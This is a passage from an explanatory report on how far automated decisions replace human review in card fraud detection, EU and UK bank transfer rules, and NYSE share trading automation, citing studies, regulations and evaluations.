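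Analysts can check only a small fraction of purchases. The larger dataset that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used contains 54.8 million purchases over 296 days, or about 185,000 a day, of which roughly 440 were fraudulent. On their partner's advice, they assumed that investigators could check at most 100 flagged cards a day. They therefore judged a model by its precision, the share of those 100 cards that were compromised. If 40 of the 100 were compromised on a day when 50 compromised cards existed, the precision would be 40%, and the model would have found 80% of the compromised cards. False alarms waste investigators' time, and if there are many, investigators may begin to ignore the model.

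Banks publish little about how long analysts take to check an alert. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazilian instant payments, assumes a median of six minutes per case, for lack of a public source. At six minutes each, the 3,196 purchases above the middle threshold in the table would take 40 analysts a full eight-hour day. Those above the low threshold would take about 145 analysts.

FICO's software also shows analysts the main reasons for a high score, such as an unusually large amount. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* compares this feature with LIME, a newer method that changes the inputs slightly and measures how the score changes. The two methods gave the same top three reasons in only 11% of the high-scoring cases. FICO concluded that its own method was better, and gave examples where LIME attributed scores to PIN failures that had not happened. Still, an analyst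 who relies on one method's list would often have seen different reasons with another method.

#### What this does to retraining

Thieves keep changing their methods, so banks keep retraining their models on recent purchases labeled as fraudulent or genuine. Investigators label the purchases they check, and cardholders report frauds they find on their statements, sometimes weeks later. After a set time, often about a month, the bank labels every remaining purchase genuine, including any fraud that nobody noticed.

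Suppose thieves start making $9 purchases at petrol stations, a pattern missing from the model's training data. The purchases get low scores, so no analyst looks at them. Some cardholders don't notice a $9 charge on a long statement. A month later those purchases enter the training data as genuine, and the next model learns to give similar purchases low scores.

The labels from investigators are fresh, but they cover only purchases that the previous model already suspected. A new model trained on them learns to tell fraud from honest purchases that look like fraud, and may do badly on ordinary purchases, which are nearly all of the purchases it scores. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the older, complete records, then averaged the two scores. They report that this worked well on more than 75 million purchases. Importance weighting, a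 standard correction that gives more influence to the less distorted examples, did not help.

A more direct remedy is to have analysts check some purchases at random. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought investigators would ignore such requests, since every random check means one fewer check on a suspicious card, but Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025), in *FIA Framework*, state that real alert systems routinely include a random selection for this purpose. Practice may well differ between banks. Revelas and Boldea (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, find the same trade-off in claims investigations, where a company can use each investigation to catch the fraud it already knows about or to learn about new kinds.

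Deng shows that some extra assumption is always necessary, because today's automatically approved purchases have no labels yet. The bank's records up to this morning could be identical whether all of those purchases are honest or all are fraudulent, so no calculation from the records can settle which is true. Under Deng's method, the bank therefore states beforehand how quickly it thinks the risk can change, and software acts only where recent random audits support it.

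On three public datasets, and assuming no change in risk, the method let software decide 84%, 67% and 81% of cases. People still had to review 24%, 46% and 43%. The shares add up to more than 100% because people also audited some of the cases the software had decided. These workloads come from simulated audits and may differ greatly from a bank's, but they show that checking the software takes a substantial part of the labour the software was meant to save.

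The problem persists with the newest models. In one *Argo-Bench* (2026) task, an AI agent reviews 308 couriers warned by a simulated company's risk engine and deactivates those who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used earlier decisions by the engine and the fraud desk as its labels. Its model scored 0.932 for ranking couriers against those labels, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score measures agreement with the earlier decisions, which could themselves have been wrong. The task's instructions had recommended these labels, and Astra noted in its report that they were only proxies.

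AI agents may also take over some of the analysts' work. Shuster and colleagues built a group of agents that gathers evidence on a suspicious purchase, draws charts and writes a report. Out of about half a million cases, they gave it the 1,500 for which a detection model's predictions were least certain. Its answers raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of fraud found, by nearly 9% on each of two research datasets. They did not test it on a bank's live queue, where a phone call often settles the case.

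### Disputes, chargebacks and who pays

When software approves a fraudulent purchase, the cardholder usually pays little or none of the loss. In the United States, federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized purchases to $50. For debit cards, the limit is $50 if the cardholder reports the loss within two business days and $500 after that, but a cardholder who ignores a statement for 60 days can lose more. European law sets the limit at €50 for lost or stolen cards, unless the customer was grossly negligent or dishonest.

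When a customer disputes a fraudulent charge, the issuer refunds it and may then recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback. The issuer usually bears the loss on purchases in a shop, as it did under floor limits, but the merchant more often bears it on online purchases, where there is no card to inspect. According to Comet's *An end-to-end guide for building and managing an ML-powered fraud detection system*, the online merchant loses both the goods and the payment and has to pay dispute fees.

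Liability limits also produce much of the training data, since customers who will get their money back have a good reason to report fraud. Siegel argues that banks can accept learning from missed frauds because each one costs money but hurts nobody badly, unlike a red light missed by a self-driving car. Falcon counts only the frauds that a cardholder has formally confirmed, and people take less trouble over small sums, so it learns less about small frauds than about large ones.

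Customers can claim refunds for fraudulent payments that went through, but a customer whose genuine purchase was declined has nothing to claim back. Some of these customers call the bank, which then corrects its record, but others pay with a different card, and the bank may never learn that the decline was a mistake.

Cardholders are better placed than analysts to spot fraud because they know what they bought. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), a survey of victims, found that those who received notifications discovered the fraud sooner than those who relied on statements. Twelve participants wanted to approve or decline transactions themselves from an alert. Some banks already do something similar for the riskiest cases. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, newer systems can text the cardholder about these directly, without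 an analyst. If the bank holds the purchase until the customer replies, a person is again approving it in advance, at no labour cost to the bank.

Total losses are large, though the figures vary in quality. Siegel gives $28.58 billion worldwide for 2021, more than a third of it in the United States. Shuster and colleagues put 2024 losses at over $12.5 billion, less than half of Siegel's total for three years earlier, so the two figures probably measure different things. Fraud has fallen relative to spending. Horan puts it at about 18 cents per $100 spent in the United States in 1992 and about 5 cents in 2014. Siegel says almost 1% of transactions were fraudulent in 1992, so even the starting point is uncertain. He credits Falcon with the fall, but terminals, cards and banks' other checks also changed over those years.

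### Is there a right to have a person look?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to giving customers such a right. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble lists fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a law may authorize automated decisions.

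The EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. Here, a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the court thought there would be a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The German court that referred the case had pointed out that SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it lacked the information.

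By that reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores could be making the decision whenever a bank nearly always declines payments above a certain score. It is less clear whether a declined payment affects anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. In *Use of artificial intelligence in e-commerce fraud*, the law firm Hunton thinks it seldom will, partly because blocking suspicious purchases protects consumers, though the firm recommends judging case by case. That argument is weak for false declines, since the person refused is not the one being protected. A better argument is that one failed purchase is usually a small matter, and the customer can pay another way.

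Blocking an account is more serious than declining a single purchase. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, according to the compliance training firm VinciWorks, partly because its software suspended drivers suspected of fraud without meaningful human involvement. The drivers lost their income while suspended. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, reports that Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025 for not properly explaining its automated rejections of credit card applications. Neither case involved a single declined purchase, so neither settles how the law treats one.

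Even where Article 22 applies, a person usually gets involved only after the sale has failed. New EU payment rules would require more automation without changing that. The Payment Services Regulation would oblige payment companies to monitor transactions, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*. Its agreed text dates from April 2026, when it still needed formal adoption. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* notes that a company that failed to monitor transactions could have to pay refunds. The same package would guarantee customers access to human support, not just automated systems, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*.

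## Instant bank transfers: sanctions checks moved out of the payment, delays added for scams

A cardholder who disputes a purchase can usually get the money back through the card network. Bank transfers were not designed to be reversed, so once the money reaches a thief's account, the victim's bank can only ask for whatever is still there. Banks used to have hours to check a transfer because they sent payments in batches at set times, but instant transfers removed that delay.

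In 2024 the European Union passed a law that set a ten-second deadline for instant bank transfers and moved sanctions checks, which needed people, out of the payment. The United Kingdom passed a law the same year that lets banks delay a payment by up to four business days when they suspect a scam.

### Ten seconds and the sanctions list

*Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires banks to offer instant euro transfers at any hour of any day. Banks had run a voluntary scheme since 2017, but at least a third of the EU's payment companies did not offer instant transfers. Euro-area banks had to be able to receive them by 9 January 2025 and send them by 9 October 2025. Banks in the other member states have until 2027.

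When the payer's bank receives an order, it checks that the account holds enough money, reserves the amount and sends the payment on. The payee's bank must credit the payee's account and confirm this within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must immediately return the money to the payer's account. In Buttazzo's terms this is a firm deadline, because a late payment is undone.

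Sanctions checks did not fit into instant transfers. EU asset freezes make it illegal to provide money to listed people and companies, and many banks complied by comparing the payer's and payee's names with the list on every transfer. According to the regulation's preamble, this flagged a very high number of transfers, the large majority of which involved nobody on the list.

The preamble gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows why most alerts would be false. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day, one of them involves a sanctioned person, and the software flags one transfer in a thousand because the names look similar. Then 999 of the 1,000 alerts are false, and a person has to compare birth dates or addresses to find the real one. A clerk had time to do that before a next-day transfer left, but not in the ten seconds an instant payment takes, so banks rejected the flagged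 instant payments. They could not raise the threshold for flagging, as they might for card fraud, because the law does not let a bank accept even a few payments to sanctioned people.

The regulation requires banks to check customers instead of payments. A bank that offers instant transfers must compare its own customers with the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once every calendar day, and immediately whenever a new or amended measure takes effect. During an instant transfer, neither bank may check the payer or the payee against those lists. Banks can check in advance because whether a customer is on a list doesn't depend on the payment. An employee can then examine a possible match while no payment is waiting.

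It also means that the payer's bank has to trust the payee's bank to have screened the payee. To support that trust, the regulation requires member states to set their maximum fines for failing to screen at at least 10% of annual turnover for a company and €5 million for an individual.

The ban on checking during the payment covers only EU asset freezes and the related bans on providing funds. It does not cover other EU sanctions, the sanctions lists of other countries such as the United States, or money-laundering rules. A bank that has to follow an American list may therefore still screen each payment by name and reject those with alerts it cannot clear in time. According to Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*, the change also applies only to certain instant payments within the EU, so banks can keep the old check for ordinary transfers.

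Data from banks are needed to tell whether fewer payments now fail. Banks must report each year the share of payments they rejected because of asset-freeze checks, starting with the period from October 2022. The Commission's evaluation of the new screening rule is not due until 9 October 2028.

### The payee's name

The regulation also requires banks to check the payee's name. When a customer enters a name and account number, their bank must ask the payee's bank whether the name matches the account, and pass on the answer before the customer can authorize the transfer. If the names almost match, perhaps because of a missing accent, the bank shows the name on the account. If they don't match, it warns that the money may go to somebody else, but the customer can still go ahead. The ten seconds start only when the bank receives the order, so the customer can take as long as they like to consider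 the warning.

The check is free and applies to ordinary transfers too. Euro-area banks have had to offer it since October 2025. A bank must refund a payment that goes astray because it failed to do the check properly, but if it did the check properly, it is not liable for money sent to the wrong account number. Customers can also ask for a daily or per-payment limit on instant transfers, and the bank must refuse any transfer above it. They can change the limit at any time before placing an order, so a fraudster who can persuade someone to make a payment can probably persuade them to raise the limit first.

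British experience suggests that name checks prevent only some scams. The largest UK banks introduced one, Confirmation of Payee, from about 2020, and it soon covered around 90% of transfers. Consumers still lost £460 million in 2023 to scams in which they sent the money themselves. A name check can expose a fake invoice that gives the thief's account number under a supplier's name. It doesn't help a victim who believes in a fake investment and has the right name for the account. UK regulators still treat the check as important. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) reports in *Fraud victims get £243 million back* that it fined Bank of Ireland UK in February 2026 for introducing the check late.

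### Holding a payment for up to four business days

These are called authorised push payment scams. A card fraud model estimates whether the person paying is really the cardholder. In a push payment scam, the real customer is paying and will say yes if the bank asks them to confirm. The bank can't tell whether a payment is a scam by checking the day before, as it can with a sanctions list, because that depends on the particular payment and what the scammer has told the customer about it. An employee may have to talk to the customer, sometimes at length, to persuade them that the story is false.

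UK law normally requires a bank transfer to reach the payee by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's summary of *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. Most people's transfers arrive far sooner through the near-instant Faster Payments system, but the next-day limit still restricted how long a bank could investigate. The banks' trade association, UK Finance, had long asked for more time. According to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, the minister responsible said the new law would help banks "break the fraudster's spell" before the money left.

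The regulations took effect on 30 October 2024. Suppose a customer orders a transfer on a Monday, in a week without holidays:

1. By the end of Tuesday, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the order.
2. If it needs more time to contact the customer or another relevant party, it can hold the payment until the end of Friday at the latest, and for no longer than it needs to decide.
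3. It must tell the customer about the delay, and Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) notes that it is liable to the customer when it uses the power.

The bank can also refuse the payment outright, but it normally has to give its reasons, according to a policy note reproduced by Addleshaw Goddard. The UK has therefore brought back pre-approval for suspected scams, so a suspicious payment waits until someone at the bank decides whether to send it.

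A bank gets ten seconds in Frankfurt and can take four days in London because legislators chose those limits, not because the technology differs. EU legislators also chose when the ten seconds begin. For a paper order, that is when the bank enters it into its system. For a company's batch of payments, it is after the bank has split the batch into separate transfers, and for an account in another currency, after the bank has converted the amount. Regulation 2024/886 itself has no equivalent of the British hold, so a bank that still has doubts when the time runs out can't delay the payment while it phones the customer.

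### Who pays for a scam

On 7 October 2024, three weeks before the delay rules began, the PSR gave banks a reason to delay suspicious payments by making refunds to scam victims compulsory. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, describes the scheme. The victim's bank must normally refund an eligible claim within five business days, up to £85,000, and can deduct an excess of up to £100. The bank that received the money pays half. The PSR had first set the limit at £415,000 and cut it after objections from the industry, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*.

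A bank can reject a claim if the customer did not take enough care, for instance by ignoring a specific warning, unless the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. Payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts are not covered.

Before this, many large banks followed a voluntary code. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most other firms refunded only 17%. On a £10,000 scam, that is an average of £6,800 from a member and £1,700 from a non-member, while the receiving bank generally paid nothing. Now the sending and receiving banks each pay about £5,000 if the claim is eligible. This gives the receiving bank a strong new reason to check for "mule" accounts used to move stolen money, which it may be able to identify. A sending bank that was outside the code has far more to lose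 than before, but one that already refunded most victims can have less to lose because it now shares the bill.

Firms' accounts to Frontier mostly fit this. Banks outside the code more often described entirely new controls, while banks inside it said the rule mainly strengthened the case for watching incoming payments. The chief executive of one bank outside the code led a review that produced new machine-learning models and a system for holding risky payments. The bank said its losses were around 50% below its own forecast.

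The refunds in the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would bring its rules closer to the UK's on this point.

### Losses and refunds since October 2024

Frontier estimates that the value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the first year than in April to December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. It rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in small purchase scams.

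Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so that its comparison would be consistent. This leaves out many investment scams, which can take 18 months to be discovered. UK Finance counts claims by the date a bank closes them, and its figures show an increase in 2025.

The rules applied to every firm at once, leaving no unaffected group to compare with, so Frontier relies on the pattern across firms. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. Part of the larger falls would have happened anyway, because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average, but it is hard to explain a 94% fall that way. The effects of refunds and the power to delay payments can't be separated, because both started in the same month.

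Some of the fraud probably moved to payments abroad, which the refund rule does not cover. Losses on these scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Firms also spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and claims handling. Frontier's main estimate is a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. If the policy caused the whole rise in international scams, and scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the estimate ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the policy was worthwhile, arguing that scams would otherwise have grown.

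Refunds to victims rose from 54% of all scam losses to 65%. The regulator's dashboard, PSR (2026), shows 88%, or £316 million over 18 months, because it leaves out claims that banks judge ineligible. Individual firms refund between 21% and 94% of losses, although some of that gap comes from differences in how they keep records.

Banks had worried that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The PSR sees no sign of this, since banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. That is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier that the standard is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. Better evidence is that only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025, so it could hardly have made the rest less careful.

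### How many payments do banks hold?

Nobody outside the banks seems to know how often they use the delay law. Frontier Economics' evaluation did not cover it. Eight of the 23 firms Frontier questioned reported introducing holds or pauses for high-risk payments, but firms don't need the law for a hold that ends by the next business day. According to Frontier's technical report, firms supplied no comparable figures on how often they hold payments, how many held payments are genuine, or how long customers wait. One firm said it had frozen more payments than ever before. Another said it held more payments at first but now resolves them faster and stops fewer genuine ones.

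This gap in the evidence is serious because the refund rule makes a missed scam expensive for the bank, while most of the inconvenience of a mistaken hold falls on the customer, which gives banks a reason to hold too many payments. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks, reported relatively few complaints about delays, and some customers were grateful once they understood why the bank had stepped in. Consumer groups were more worried about frozen accounts, which can leave someone who depends on online banking without money, and about how banks handle claims. One stakeholder described a victim who felt that her bank had treated her worse than the criminal had.

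Some in the industry object that the rules put the cost on banks, although many scams start on social media or by phone, and social media and phone companies pay nothing under this scheme. Firms that offer payments through banks' apps complain about how many screens customers must get through, which one source puts at between six and 16.

Business payments are the hardest case. They tend to be larger, so they look riskier, and a hold can stop a company from paying its staff or completing a property purchase. The bank's legal deadline for deciding may be days after the wages are due.

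## Share trading: how orders stopped waiting for a person

In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, adopted a rule that made it very hard for slower, human traders to compete. The SEC never ordered anyone to trade within a fraction of a second, whereas European and British legislators wrote their payment deadlines into law. By 2005 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had been automating parts of its trading for almost thirty years.

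### A trade in the specialist's hands

Each share on the NYSE had a specialist, a dealer who was responsible for trading in it and worked from a fixed post on the exchange floor. Floor brokers, who traded for customers, gathered around the post. Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, give the example of an electronic order to buy 1,000 shares. Before 2006 it would have gone roughly like this:

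1. The exchange's delivery system brought the order to the specialist's post.
2. The specialist looked at the sell orders already waiting. Floor brokers standing at the post could offer shares they had not advertised to anyone.
3. The specialist completed the trade by hand, at a single price. Of the 1,000 shares, 500 came from a waiting electronic order, 300 from a floor broker and 200 from the specialist's own holding.
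4. The exchange reported the trade to the buyer's broker.

A matching engine is a program that does the same job using a list of waiting orders, sorted by price and then by time of arrival. If the list contains offers of 500 shares at $50.00 and 700 at $50.01, the engine fills the 1,000-share order with 500 at each price, an average of $50.005, without anyone reviewing it. The floor broker and the specialist, who would have supplied the other 500 shares at $50.00, can take part only if their own orders are already on the list.

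So the people on the floor could get a customer a better price. But because they acted last, they could also take advantage of a customer by looking at an order from outside and trading with it only when that suited them.

### Electronic delivery, small orders and rival networks

The NYSE automated the delivery of orders long before it automated the trades. Its DOT system began in 1976 with orders for 100 shares. The exchange later extended the system to larger orders and renamed it SuperDOT in 1984. Like the terminals on Visa's early authorization network, the system delivered requests faster but left the decision to a person. The floor still accounted for 70% of trading volume in 1990–91.

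Nasdaq had no trading floor. Its dealers, called market makers, posted prices on screens and did much of their trading by telephone. During the crash of October 1987, many of them didn't answer their phones. Nasdaq already had a Small Order Execution System (SOES), which filled customers' small orders automatically at the best posted price. After the crash, Nasdaq made the system compulsory for market makers in its main shares, so they could no longer refuse small orders at the prices they had posted. Day traders learned to use the system to trade at an old price before the dealer had updated it, and dealers called them "SOES bandits".

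In the 1990s, electronic networks such as Island and Archipelago matched customers' orders with each other, without a dealer. The NYSE automated more slowly. In 2000 it introduced automatic execution for orders of up to 1,099 shares, but customers had to request it and then wait 30 seconds before using it again. Until 2003, specialists also updated the exchange's best prices by hand. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, by Hendershott and co-authors, found that when software took over this task, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for large companies' shares. Because the exchange introduced the software for different shares at different times, the study could separate its effect from other trends.

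From January 2002 the NYSE published its list of waiting orders, at first every ten seconds, so traders outside the building could see more of what was happening inside. By June 2006 the floor's share of volume had fallen to slightly more than 20%. Most of that decline happened because customers chose to send electronic orders that needed less help from the floor, before any regulation pushed them to.

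### Why Regulation NMS penalised human quotes

The SEC adopted Regulation NMS (for "national market system") in 2005. Its central provision, Rule 611, is called the trade-through rule because it restricts trading "through" a better price at another exchange. In an example from Mondaq's *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule* (2026), if Exchange A displays an offer to sell at $29.99, Exchange B can't execute a trade at $30.00 without first sending an order to buy the cheaper shares at A. The SEC hoped this would encourage investors to display good prices, since other exchanges couldn't bypass them.

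The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) limited the protection to quotes that were "immediately and automatically accessible". Under the full definition, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the federal code, an exchange that receives an order marked "immediate-or-cancel" must "immediately and automatically" execute it, cancel any part it can't fill, tell the sender what it did, and update the displayed price. A quote that a specialist handled by hand would not have qualified, even if the specialist did all of this in half a second.

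The Congressional Research Service's *Trade-Through Rule Reform* describes the SEC's December 2004 proposal, which would have let traders bypass a manual quote but not an automated one. It uses the NYSE as its example of a manual market. Under the proposal, if the $29.99 offer in the example came from a specialist quoting by hand, Exchange B could ignore it and trade at $30.00, and the person offering the better price would lose the sale.

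There was a reasonable argument for the distinction. A buyer who must chase a price on a slow exchange may wait ten seconds and find that both that price and the $30.00 offer have gone. Making everybody wait for the slowest exchange would have given the NYSE floor a legal privilege. Without the protection, though, people on the floor had to offer something valuable enough for traders to come to them voluntarily.

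The NYSE said it was automating further because customers wanted to choose between speed and the chance of a better price, growing volume would be easier to handle automatically, and Rule 611 would protect only fast markets. The record doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

### The Hybrid Market

The NYSE switched shares to its new system, the Hybrid Market, in groups between October 2006 and January 2007. Automatic execution became the default, its limit rose from 1,099 shares to a million, and an order could continue to the next price when the shares at the best price ran out. Specialists could trade through their own algorithms, under rules meant to replicate what they had been allowed to do by hand. Some of them joked that "Hybrid" stood for "Have Your Bags Ready In December", according to WatersTechnology's *'Hybrid Market' Spurs Specialists' Layoffs*.

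Hendershott and Moulton used the change to measure the value of floor trading. They paired each of 500 NYSE shares with a Nasdaq share of similar price and company size, then compared the 20 trading days before each switch with the 20 days after. Hybrid did not affect Nasdaq shares, so if trading costs rose on the NYSE but not on Nasdaq, general market conditions could not explain the rise.

Trades became much faster after Hybrid. In the 2007 paper, the time to complete an order fell from about seven seconds to two for shares in the largest companies, and from 37 seconds to 16 for shares in the smallest. These figures include some orders with a price limit. For market orders, which accept the best price available, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) reports a fall from ten seconds to less than one.

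Trading also became more expensive. The usual measure of cost is the effective spread, which is twice the distance between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices. The spread rose by 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) relative to the Nasdaq shares, from an average of 5.56, except among the smallest companies, where the results were too noisy to show an effect. On a $10,000 purchase, the buyer's half of the spread went from about $2.78 to $3.05. The few seconds saved probably didn't matter to someone buying shares for retirement, but a fund that split a large order into hundreds of pieces might have found the speed well worth the money.

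The 2007 paper attributes the higher cost to the decline of the floor, whose share of trading in these stocks fell from 15% to 11% around the switch. Floor traders who met every day could punish a colleague who exploited them, for instance by offering worse trades later. Before Hybrid, prices moved less against the other side after trades between floor traders than after fully electronic ones, which fits this explanation, but after Hybrid they moved more.

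This is good evidence that Hybrid raised costs, but weaker evidence that the loss of people on the floor did. The statistical method assumes that Hybrid affected spreads only by reducing floor activity, but Hybrid changed several other things at the same time. Larger automatic orders could have made trading riskier for whoever posted prices, even if the number of people on the floor had stayed the same. The 2011 article attributes the wider spreads to adverse selection, the risk of trading with somebody who knows more than you do. NYSE spreads fell over the full year around the switch, but Nasdaq's fell further.

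The two papers disagree about whether prices became more accurate. The earlier one found no change in efficiency, but the published article found less noise in prices and concluded that they had become more efficient. The published article deserves more weight, though the improvement may not have been large, since the same researchers' earlier tests missed it.

### Back to manual after a large move

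Hybrid kept a role for people when prices moved quickly. The exchange gave each share a price range, bounded by what it called Liquidity Replenishment Points. If a share trading at $50 had a range of $49.50 to $50.50, a burst of selling that pushed it down to $49.50 would stop automatic execution and return the share to the specialist's auction. The specialist could then look for buyers before automatic execution resumed. The exchange wanted to catch mistaken orders and dampen sudden moves.

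Manual trading was only for exceptions, which were rare. Immediately after the introduction, the market was in automatic mode 98.9% of the time, which leaves about four minutes of manual trading in a 6½-hour day for the average share. In February 2007 the exchange loosened the limits, which would have made the interruptions rarer still.

The arrangement's weakness was that a person could slow trading in a share on the NYSE but not on other exchanges. While a share was in manual mode, its NYSE quote no longer qualified for protection under Regulation NMS, so other exchanges could ignore it and keep trading. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), a study of the NYSE's automation from 2003 to 2012, is more positive about the arrangement. It uses the Flash Crash of 2010 to argue that a design is more resilient if it preserves the relationships between people on the floor. The crash also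 led regulators to adopt market-wide rules for automatic pauses.

### From milliseconds to microseconds

Once computers were trading with each other, the time available to act on a price difference kept shrinking. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied two investments that both follow the S&P 500 share index, a futures contract and a fund that trades like a share. When one rises, the other should too, but it takes a moment to catch up. During that moment, a fast trader can buy the one that hasn't risen yet and sell the other. The median length of that moment fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed.

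The profit from each opportunity stayed about the same, but traders' heavy spending on speed had changed who got it. Even the 97 milliseconds of 2005 would have been too short for a person to react.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using the London Stock Exchange's message records. The records include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they reveal the losers of a race, whereas ordinary market data show only completed trades. For the shares in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest London-listed companies, the researchers found about one race a minute per share, or some 500 in a trading day. The most common race lasted 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

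A typical race was worth only about half the smallest permitted price step. Together, races cost traders about 0.5 basis points, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs without races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that races are worth around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from British data, so it is less certain than the counts of races.

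### What traders still decide

No person decides whether to join one of these races. People choose the strategy, set its parameters, decide how much capital to risk on it, and can switch it off. Firms also put automatic limits on the orders their programs send.

An investment fund that wanted a lot of IBM shares used to have a floor broker stand at the IBM post and buy a few at a time, to avoid driving up the price. Now a trader might tell a program to buy 200,000 shares by the close, stay below 10% of the market's volume and pay no more than a certain price. The program chooses the timing, price and size of each small order. The trader sets the rules instead of approving each order, but still has most of a day to notice a problem and change the instructions.

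Judgement matters more when a share trades little. In Hendershott and Moulton's sample, average daily trading in a company's shares was about $102 million for the largest companies and about $2 million for the smallest. An order worth $1 million is therefore about 1% of a day's trading in one of the largest companies and half of a day's trading in one of the smallest. No parameter setting will hide an order that is half of a day's trading, so a trader may do better by negotiating with a single seller.

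The NYSE recognised this to some extent when it automated. At first it left 43 stocks out of Hybrid, including Berkshire Hathaway, whose shares cost about $100,000 each and traded in lots of ten, so the smallest normal order was worth about $1 million. Specialists also kept running the opening and closing auctions by hand.

### Changing the deadline

Budish and colleagues blame the races on exchanges handling orders one at a time in order of arrival, which means somebody is always first, even if only by a nanosecond. They propose that exchanges instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them together in an auction at a single price.

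Suppose that in one 100-millisecond interval buyers bid for 300 shares at $50.03, 200 at $50.02 and 400 at $50.00. Sellers offer 200 at $49.99, 300 at $50.02 and 300 at $50.04. At $50.02, buyers want 500 shares and sellers will supply 500, so all 500 trade at that price. It makes no difference who arrived first within the interval. If several traders notice that one seller's price is out of date, they have to outbid each other for the shares, and the seller gets the higher price. Being 10 microseconds faster helps only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is 0.01% of the time.

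In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues add that continuous markets treat computers as if they were infinitely fast. Their model predicts that batching would make small crashes less likely because more shares would be on offer at each price. The 17% saving estimated from the London data is also a calculation of what would happen without races, rather than a result from an exchange that tried batching.

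One practical objection is that a trader who buys in one market and sells in another wants to know immediately whether the first trade succeeded, and with auctions would have to wait a tenth of a second. If only one exchange introduced auctions, it could therefore lose those traders to rivals that trade continuously. The narrower spreads after 2003 suggest that fast trading also has benefits, and a reform might lose some of them. In *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, slides published by the New York Fed, Budish accepts that high-frequency trading has good effects and blames the bad ones on the market's design.

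IEX, a trading venue that became a stock exchange in 2016, took a smaller step: it delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. Its own system receives other exchanges' prices without that delay, so it can update certain customers' orders before a fast trader reaches them. Rival exchanges and trading firms objected that a deliberately delayed quote was not "immediately" accessible and so didn't deserve protection under Rule 611. Some also thought it unfair that IEX's own updates weren't delayed. The SEC approved the exchange and accepted delays too short to matter, which its staff took to mean less than a millisecond. A tenth-of-a-second auction would last 100 times as long as that limit.

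The evidence on such delays is encouraging but thin. *High Frequency Trading* (2019), a bibliography, summarises a 2018 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, which found that after one market introduced a speed bump, spreads narrowed, more shares were on offer, and traders cancelled fewer orders. The study covers only that market, and other things may have changed there at the same time.

Neither proposal would give people time to approve trades. A much longer auction could, as the NYSE's manual opening and closing auctions did, but investors would have to wait minutes for each trade throughout the day.

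### The plan to repeal Rule 611

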